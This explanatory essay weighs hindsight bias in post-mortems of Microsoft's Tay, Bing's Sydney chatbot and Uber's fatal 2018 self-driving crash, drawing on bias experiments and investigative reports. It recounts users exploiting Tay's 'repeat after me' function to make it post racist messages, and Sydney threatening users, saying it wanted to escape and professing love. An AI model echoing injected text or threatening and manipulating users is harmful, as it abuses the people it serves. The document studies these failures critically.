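# Hindsight in post-mortems of Microsoft's Tay, Bing's Sydney and Uber's 2018 fatal crash

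## When is "they should have seen it coming" a fair charge, and when is it hindsight?

A post-mortem is an account that a company, investigator or commentator writes to explain why a failure happened. Post-mortems of AI systems often include the claim that anyone could have seen the failure coming, and critics said this about three well-known cases. In March 2016 Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. In February 2023 the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which sometimes called itself Sydney, produced threats and declarations of love in conversations with early users.

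The charge is sometimes fair, since companies do ignore good warnings. But people who know how events turned out are poor judges of how things looked beforehand, and psychologists have a rough idea of how large the error is.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning the outcome. Someone who says a crash was bound to happen may be showing this bias. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. An example is granting that the crash was a freak event but still calling the decision reckless only because a person died. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of trust in automation, distinguishes the two by whether the estimated likelihood of the event changes, as in hindsight bias, or the rating of the decision changes even though the odds stay the same, as in outcome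 bias.

### What knowing the ending does to judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the first of them. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. One group read only that. Four other groups also read a sentence giving one of the endings as the true one, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

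In one run, students who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six runs, and in all 24, people who had read that an ending happened rated it likelier than people who were told no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an ending happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

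Another result from the same experiment may matter more for post-mortems. Fischhoff asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students given no ending rated it 4.28, those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78. Believing they knew the British had won, the last group saw the fact as a sign of that victory. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise at Pearl Harbor and made the same point that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

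Trying to ignore the reported outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, students had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and they still rated the probability of the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. In a third, they had to guess the answers of other students who did not know, and the gap was 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people forecast what would happen on them. Months later, if the same people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So a commentator's sincere memory of having expected a failure is weak evidence unless a dated text backs it up.

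In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. If the judgments follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome will give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. The effect was smaller for case histories and real events, the kind post-mortems examine, than for almanac questions. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small and which converts to about the same effect size.

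Direct repeats of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a larger effect than the meta-analytic average, and two failures. One of the failures is Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although an exploratory pooling of all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The evidence supports a modest average effect that varies a good deal with the task. An effect of that size can tip a close judgment, but it is far too small to justify dismissing every confident critic as biased by hindsight.

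Testing for outcome bias requires a different experiment, in which everyone knows the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy. The same students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of them whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, although all seven had let outcomes affect their ratings. The sample was tiny, but *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of the heart-surgery question with the same pattern, with ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

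### The drawbridge

Courts face both problems in every negligence case. American judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under it, a defendant who skipped a precaution is liable if the cost of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). P must be the probability as it stood before the accident.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply that rule after the fact. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator on duty through the winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring an operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some students heard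 the case as a planning hearing, before anything had happened. Others heard it as a trial, after the city had decided against the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both versions, including a memo from the city's disaster commission that recommended considering a winter operator.

Beforehand, 24% of the students (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator. After the flood, 57% (29 of 51) said the city should have done so.

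Half of the students in the trial version also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have gone. The warning made no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

Kamin and Rachlinski note several limits of their study, including that the participants were students who judged alone and that a trial invites blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. The gap between 24% and 57% also doesn't show which group was right. People may underrate dangers that have not yet happened, so some of the error may lie in foresight. Still, jurors are supposed to judge defendants by what seemed reasonable beforehand, and the jurors in this study did not manage it. More recent work points to the same mechanism. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, by Kneer and Skoczen, reports ten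 preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in which a harmful outcome made harm seem more probable in retrospect, which in turn raised judgments of negligence.

### Does the same happen with AI failures?

People probably blame an automated system more when the outcome is worse, even if it behaved the same way, though the direct evidence is thin. In the closest experiment, reported in *The Blame Game*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues showed 206 people in the UK six traffic emergencies involving self-driving or human-driven cars, such as a child running out between parked cars. The vehicle reacted the same way each time, for instance by swerving, but the incident ended in a near miss, property damage, or property damage and an injury. Participants assigned more blame when the outcome was more severe. They also blamed a self-driving system more than a human driver, but only when the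 incident caused some harm.

That looks like outcome bias, with two reservations. Assigning blame is different from judging the quality of a decision, and Baron and Hershey note that it can make sense to punish worse consequences more severely. People may also see a swerve that ends in a parked car as worse driving than one that hits nothing.

Other studies found the opposite. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that participants blamed an artificial agent less when it caused harm than when, by luck, it caused none, and also attributed less knowledge to it. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, an experiment on driving assistants, people held an active AI assistant far more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. Outcomes clearly affect how people judge machines, but the direction of the effect seems to depend on the machine and on the question asked.

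Newer studies mostly examine who gets the blame. In January 2026 Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law* that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same illegal manoeuvres. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* found a similar tendency among 967 trial judges. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) examines how mock jurors reassign fault when they can no longer assign any to a generative AI system. A search of work up to December 2026 found no experiment on an AI failure like Kamin and Rachlinski's on the flood, in which one group judged the risk beforehand and another judged it afterwards. Applying their percentages to chatbots or test cars is therefore extrapolation.

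### Four checks

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospect on the 1975 experiments, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Accident researchers reached a similar practice through their own work. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's reprinted paper quotes the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues, who argue that reviewers who know the outcome lose sight of the uncertainties and trade-offs that practitioners faced, so the correct choice looks easy. The only explanation left is then that somebody was careless, and the inquiry tends to stop at that person.

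This happens to professionals too. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of patient-safety investigations, worse outcomes led participants to assign more responsibility to the staff involved. The paper contrasts this with safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that human error is a symptom of trouble in the system. To find that trouble, an investigator has to work out what people could see at the time and why their actions made sense to them.

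For an AI failure, that reconstruction comes down to four questions.

1. Was there a pre-event record of the risk, that is, documents, data or warnings that one can date to before the failure?
2. Was the failure foreseeable in detail, or only in kind?
3. Did similar systems with the same warning signs run without trouble?
4. Was a precaution available, and what would it have cost?

The pre-event record comes first because memory is unreliable. When outsiders can't see that record, the outcome itself is some evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome bears on the earlier probability or on the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey likewise accept that someone who doesn't know what a decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker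 has a motive to hide what they knew. This applies to companies that keep their test results private, but the outcome is much weaker evidence once the documents come out.

A failure is foreseeable in kind when people could expect its general type but not its time, place or form. In the drawbridge flood, witnesses described how ice, debris or loose boats might dam the river, but nobody could have predicted which barge or which night. Critics often prove that a failure was foreseeable in kind and then write as though someone had predicted it in detail. Foreseeability in kind can still justify blame if a general precaution would have covered the whole type.

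Post-mortems skip the comparison with similar systems more often than any other check, because hardly anyone investigates a launch that went well. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot passages in news text that are likely to bias a reader. Its signs of hindsight bias include citing early warnings selectively and ignoring the uncertainty of the time. Its example of fair retrospective writing first reports that analysts had disagreed, then adds that the critics turned out to be right.

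An invented example shows how this check and the question of cost fit together. Suppose that 20 companies each launch a chatbot, and that before each launch a tester writes the same memo, warning that users may provoke the system into abusive output. Nineteen launches go without incident, and one ends in a scandal that costs the company $1,000,000. The memo preceded a failure in 1 of 20 launches, which implies a risk of 5%, though the sample is small and the true rate could be below 1% or as high as about 25%. But reporters will dig up only the memo at the company that failed, so their readers will see one warning followed by one disaster, and the warning will look decisive.

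The company may still have been negligent, depending on what the filter would have cost. A 5% chance of losing $1,000,000 is an expected loss of $50,000. If a filter that would have prevented the scandal cost $10,000, the company was negligent by Hand's formula for not buying it. So were the 19 companies that skipped the filter and had no scandal, though no one will write a post-mortem about them. If the filter cost $100,000, the memo would have been the same, but all 20 companies together would have had to spend $2,000,000 to prevent a $1,000,000 loss, so going without the filter was a defensible choice.

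## Were the failures of Tay and Bing's Sydney as obvious beforehand as critics said afterwards?

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, as a research project on conversation. The bot had the persona of a flippant 19-year-old, and people could chat with it on Twitter and on messaging services such as Kik. On launch day Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within about a day Tay had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, including one that praised Hitler.

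Some users got these results by typing "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next. Others got them with almost no effort. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), a journalist describes expressing doubt that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry and getting an abusive line about Taylor Swift in reply.

That article, published on March 24, argued that Tay's behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft", since people act horribly online all the time. Three days later, The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* mocked Microsoft's "seeming cluelessness" about a launch that had turned out "entirely predictably". Neither writer cited a prediction from before the launch. These reactions, like the ones to Sydney below, are examples rather than a measured sample, so they can't show how many commentators agreed.

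In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (March 25, 2016), Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft had its own reasons to describe the failure this way, because a coordinated attack sounds harder to foresee than a badly designed feature.

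Lee also brought up XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Fortune's launch-day article put XiaoIce's audience at 15 million people on the social network Weibo, and according to Motherboard it never met the kind of abuse that Tay did. XiaoIce's record must have looked reassuring to a team planning Tay, but it came from a different public on a different network. Santa Clara University, comparing the two bots, quotes a New York Times report that Chinese users turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken and often told it "I love you". Motherboard criticized Microsoft for overlooking how abusive Twitter often is, and good experience on Weibo did not answer that criticism.

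### Warnings from 2008 and 2011

The fullest argument that Microsoft should have foreseen Tay's failure is *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, by the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017). Unlike most critics, they can cite what they wrote before Tay was released. In 2008 they wrote that everyone who designs or deploys an artificial agent shares responsibility for avoiding harm, and that not knowing how the agent will eventually behave is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they wrote that they would rather have agents be "boringly predictable", and that developers' duty to the public should restrict their use of self-modifying code.

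Miller and colleagues argue that learning software changes its behaviour in response to what people feed it, so its developers can't know how it will behave once the public uses it. Developers should therefore expect unwelcome surprises and guard against them before release, whereas Microsoft reacted only after Tay had become abusive. Miller and colleagues concede that Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular risk, but they say it should have expected to be surprised in some way.

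This shows that the general kind of failure was foreseeable, but that kind is very broad. The warnings of 2008 and 2011 cover any program that learns from the public. If XiaoIce learned from its users as Tay did, the warnings applied to it too, so Microsoft could not have used them to predict which of its two chatbots would go wrong. They also don't cover a bot repeating a sentence on command, which requires no learning. At one point the paper reasons backwards from the outcome. It treats the developers' surprise as proof that they released Tay without a clear sense of what it might do, which it calls reckless. By this standard, the release would have been just as reckless if nobody had attacked Tay, but there would have been no surprise to cite as proof.

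Still, Miller and colleagues propose precautions against this whole kind of failure, including using volunteers, controlling the input, and getting an outside review like the one universities require for experiments on people. They also say that staff should at least have monitored Tay for its first 24 hours, closely enough that the public never saw an offensive tweet.

At five seconds a tweet, checking 96,000 tweets would have taken about 133 hours, or 17 people each working an eight-hour shift. Microsoft could easily have paid for that, although the delay would have made some of the exchanges less lively.

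### Did safer practice already exist?

In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson made the more damaging charge that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the established state of the art was already higher. If she is right, Microsoft fell short of what other developers were already doing, and the criticism doesn't depend on imagining what a far-sighted developer would have done.

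But Bryson doesn't say which safeguards made up that standard, and the post shows that people in the field disagreed about whether developers are responsible for what their bots do. Tony Veale had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots didn't understand agency. Alex Champandard, another AI developer, argued that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson answered that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and invited the public to talk to. Bryson also praised Microsoft for taking responsibility.

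Lee's own statement is the best evidence that safer practice existed. If Microsoft had already put filters on Tay, then filtering was known before the launch, and the question is why so much got through. The day after the launch, MIT Technology Review cited the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who suggested having Tay refuse to discuss words such as "Holocaust" or give a canned reply. The magazine added that Microsoft should have kept Tay from repeating comments, which seemed to have caused some of the trouble.

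This advice came after the event, but the flaw in the repeat function was easy to find beforehand. A tester who typed a slur after "repeat after me" would have found it within a minute, and removing the function would have had almost no downside. Critics who said the whole episode was predictable were right about the repeat function but claimed too much overall, since nothing on record would have let Microsoft predict the scale of the attack or the bot's unprompted insults.

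It takes even less hindsight to fault what happened next, because Microsoft had already had ample warning. On March 30, the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Sydney's first two weeks

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay had pushed the company to solve such problems so as not to repeat its mistakes. That month Microsoft released a far more capable chatbot, the new Bing. According to Fortune (2023), it opened on February 7 as a limited preview for people who signed up, and Microsoft planned to extend it to millions within weeks.

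By February 16 users were posting screenshots of arguments with the chatbot. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023) described it insisting that the year was 2022 and telling someone who doubted its accuracy that they had "not been a good user". When Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours, it said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

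At first some of the press treated Bing's behaviour as unexpected. On February 18, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that Microsoft's use of ChatGPT technology in Bing had surprised few people, but that the bot's weirdness was a surprise. Six days later, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that a user in India had complained of the same behaviour the previous November. Ben Schmidt, a designer at the data company Nomic, had found the complaint on a Microsoft support forum in the days between the two articles.

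The commentary then became harsher. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that he had first suspected a hoax, because the alternative was that Microsoft had known in November and "powered through". The Decoder stated that Microsoft knew about the bot's quirks. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) called it "bewildering" that the company had missed "some of the more obvious flaws". Hindsight may have influenced these judgments, but the critics also had new evidence, which is a legitimate reason to judge more harshly.

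People also disagreed about the cause. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote on February 21 that very long chat sessions could confuse the model and lead to a tone the company had not intended. By then Microsoft had capped chats, at first at five turns. Outside observers suspected that Microsoft had used an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 and had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

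Microsoft has since said that it first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, which supports the first half of that suspicion. The second half remains unsettled. The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggested that Microsoft released the model without such training, while an account in The New Yorker said that the model had received it. The two explanations are compatible, since a poorly trained model might go wrong mostly in long chats. The difference between them still matters for blame, because managers would know that they had skipped a standard step, but wouldn't know how the model behaved thirty turns into a conversation unless somebody had tested it.

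### What testers had reported

The forum thread dates from November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, as Willison (2023) noted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. A user named Deepa Gupta wrote that Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative asked whether the post was about Bing.

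No document like Gupta's thread exists for Tay. The ethicists had warned in their papers about learning software in general, while Gupta described Sydney, by name, showing much the same hostility that reporters met in February. If the thread is genuine, Sydney's failure was foreseeable in some detail.

The thread's strength as a warning is harder to judge. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Gupta had also sworn at the bot and threatened it, although many customers can be expected to do the same. Schmidt pointed to the thread only after the scandal had begun. To judge how strong the warning was, one would need to know how many people tested Sydney and how many of them got hostile replies.

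Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but soon acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts. She argued, however, that they should have foreseen this general kind of failure, because Tay and later bots had shown that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them.

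Microsoft's other defence was that only the public could have found the problem. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar remark by Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. They may well be right about labs, but Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, in India, where at least one tester had found the problem.

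### What OpenAI and the safety board knew

In February 2023 Microsoft played down the link between those tests and the new Bing. A spokesperson told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models. If Gupta had talked to a different, weaker model, the complaint would be weaker evidence about the one Microsoft launched.

That reply turned out to be incomplete. In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4. Microsoft has said that it and OpenAI set up the joint board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before release.

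Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's version of the article contains only that denial. After publication Microsoft reversed itself, and Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited test, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. It is unclear whether Gupta's rude replies came from that model or an older one.

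Kokotajlo also said that the board had learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and had done nothing to stop the wider release. This claim matters more for foreseeability because, if it is right, the people responsible for safety had heard about the problem before the launch. That is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's "zero negative feedback". But Kokotajlo had heard at least part of this from others. In the statements quoted, Shaw confirmed the early model and the missing review but didn't mention the strange behaviour.

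*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists among the OpenAI board's grievances that Altman had not told it about the unapproved test. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's readiness team, described the test in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said that the model had not posed a huge risk and that the worry was about setting a precedent. The breach is therefore good evidence of a careless process but weaker evidence that a review would have caught Sydney's hostility, especially as the board approved the test afterwards.

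Later in 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training. TheWrap ran the story under the headline *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* said that the warning had "proved prescient".

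Microsoft may have been warned, but the public learned of the warning months after the failure, from press reports rather than a dated memo, so people may have remembered it as clearer than it was. Advice to slow down is also less specific than Gupta's complaint. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not accept that the company had been hasty. In an interview that HKCERT quotes, he said Microsoft had held the model back while it built "a safety harness", but could not do all the work of aligning a model in the lab.

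### Where the verdicts differ

The case against Microsoft is stronger for Sydney than for Tay on the first two checks, the pre-event record and the level of detail. Before Tay, there were general warnings about learning software, and it was well known how people behave on Twitter. Sydney's failure was preceded by a written complaint about the product itself, and possibly by a series of reports that reached the safety board.

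The third check, how similar systems fared, somewhat supports Microsoft in both cases. XiaoIce had run without a comparable scandal, and ChatGPT had reached millions of people by February 2023 without becoming known for threatening them. Neither comparison is close, because XiaoIce had friendlier users than Tay and Sydney apparently ran on a newer model than ChatGPT. Matsakis could also point to failures, including a scientific research bot that Meta withdrew after the bot invented a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

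Tay looks worse than Sydney when judged by the burden of the precautions. Microsoft could have removed Tay's repeat function with almost no effort, and it didn't need to predict an organised attack to see why it should. For Sydney, the burden depends on the precaution. A cap on chat length was easy enough that Microsoft imposed one within two weeks, but to choose it in advance the company had to know that long chats were the trigger. Delaying the launch for more training would have been a much greater burden while Microsoft was racing Google, and the main harm it would have prevented was some distressing conversations in a limited preview. On those facts alone, a long delay is hard to justify by Judge Hand's formula, but Microsoft could easily have justified reading the feedback from a test it had already run.

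Microsoft can fairly be criticised for leaving an obvious vulnerability in Tay, and for either failing to listen to its own testers about Sydney or hearing them and going ahead anyway. Which of the two happened with Sydney depends on what the tests in India found. When Matsakis asked about those tests in February 2023, Microsoft said only that their "insights" had informed its work.

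## How did the NTSB's report on the Uber crash differ from the public commentary?

Elaine Herzberg died in the Uber crash on a Sunday night. By Monday Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had seen footage from the car and made the first official comment, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", with a computer or a person driving. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reported her explanation that Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". The next day, according to Phoenix New Times, Moir went further and told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable".

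On Wednesday the police released the video, and opinion turned against Uber. It shows Herzberg pushing her bicycle across an otherwise empty road, and the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down until just before the impact. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Experts*, an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said that Herzberg "did not come out of nowhere" and that the car's laser and radar sensors should have detected her. Levin's *Uber Crash Shows ‘Catastrophic Failure’ Of Self-Driving Technology, Experts Say* (2018) reported that experts thought the car had failed at one of its most basic functions. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *It certainly looks bad for Uber* (2018) that any properly working one should have avoided the crash, whatever mistakes the pedestrian made.

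These critics were saying that the car should have stopped, which is different from saying that Uber should have known it wouldn't. The car's data could settle the first claim. Jeff Kaufman, a Google employee, wrote at the time, before the data were public, that he expected them to show that the system "had all the information it needed to stop in time". He was right, and he quotes the post in *Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019). Fortune made the second claim six days after Herzberg's death, in the headline of Morris (2018), *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*.

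The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months examining the crash. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### How dark was the road?

Moir and many of the critics had relied on the same poor video, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Experts who worked from it disagreed about whether a human driver could have stopped in time. Templeton wrote that nobody could have if the road had been as dark as it looked in the video, though he suspected that a human eye would have seen more than the camera did. A forensic engineer quoted by TahawulTech concluded that a typical driver would have stopped about eight feet short of Herzberg.

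Four nights after the crash, police and NTSB investigators went back to the road at the same hour. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood along the likely path with a bicycle while another officer drove the Uber car towards the spot. The driver could see the stand-in from 637 feet away. The stand-in was easier to spot because the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver knew that someone would be there. But the investigators also judged that visibility was "considerably greater" than it appears in the video, and that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for an operator to see her.

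By June, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the police department whose chief had called the crash unavoidable was calling it "entirely avoidable".

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's data allowed the NTSB to reconstruct how the software had handled Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, outside the car's path |
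| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
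| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and predicted its path from scratch. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. Neither rule allowed for an object crossing the road, and no classification lasted long enough for the software to detect that Herzberg was crossing.

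Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It had also limited how hard the car could brake. If braking within that limit couldn't prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Kaufman called the delay "absolutely nuts", but the NTSB wrote that such a delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. The NTSB objected to Uber both delaying the braking and ruling out hard braking that could make a crash less severe, a combination that left less to fall back on if the operator didn't react.

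Much of the press focused on another flaw, that the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Templeton argued in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019) that this played no part in the crash, because the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. He thought the real error was that the system discarded her earlier positions. The NTSB did list the crosswalk flaw among the reasons the software failed to predict her path, but Templeton's argument seems sound for this crash.

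### What Uber had on record

The NTSB criticised Uber for lacking safety redundancy, meaning backup safeguards that work when others fail. Most of its evidence dates from before the crash, and it did not expect a prototype to work perfectly.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, although elsewhere the NTSB wrote "occasionally". Uber trained operators for this hazard on a closed course, with motorised dummies as pedestrians, but didn't design its software to account for jaywalkers.

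That left a great deal to the operator, and Uber had evidence that operators were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. The true number was probably higher, since managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos.

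In the middle of that period, in September and October 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber said that a new tablet had made note-taking easy enough for one person and that the change let the company run more cars. But the second operator had also helped watch the road and given the first a reason to stay off the phone.

Psychologists had long known that people monitor an automated system less closely when it rarely fails. This is called automation complacency, and the NTSB cites research on it going back decades. CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018) mentions a 1994 NTSB review that found inadequate monitoring by the crew in 31 of 37 serious airline accidents. In 2017 the NTSB also cited overreliance on automation in a Florida car crash and asked six carmakers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying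 attention.

On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving-truck division, also emailed a warning to executives and lawyers. According to Wired, Miller wrote that some operators seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He urged Uber to restore the second operator it had removed from each car and said that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely. Miller didn't predict a pedestrian's death, and executives had little time to act on his email, but they had known about the phone violations for months.

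Other evidence was reassuring. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and its cars didn't hit a pedestrian in any of them. In 33, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The stretch of road where Herzberg died had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years. Templeton added that passengers had seen Uber's cars slow down or brake for people crossing that road outside crosswalks. Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots* quotes Raj Rajkumar, a self-driving-car researcher at Carnegie Mellon, who found the failure to detect a jaywalker puzzling.

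The route was an 11.2-mile loop, so the 50,000 runs come to about 560,000 miles. Fatal crashes are rare even among ordinary drivers, so a clean record over that distance can't show that a car is safe. An attentive operator could also have hidden the software's faults by taking over in time.

Of the four checks for a fair charge, the pre-event record counts most heavily against Uber. Uber could have foreseen the kind of software failure that occurred, though not the exact one, and it had already caught operators looking at their phones, the same lapse that left Herzberg without a backup. The comparison with similar programmes doesn't help Uber either, since Templeton wrote that almost all other teams used two people per car. A second operator would have cost Uber more wages or meant fewer cars on the road, but reviewing more of the video it was already recording would have taken little more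 than managers' time.

### Where hindsight could have crept in

In judging Vasquez, the NTSB considered what a person could have seen. When the sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a gentle curve. Drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lanes, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point. It made a second calculation from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened, and found that a driver would still have had about 1.9 seconds to begin braking hard. It concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

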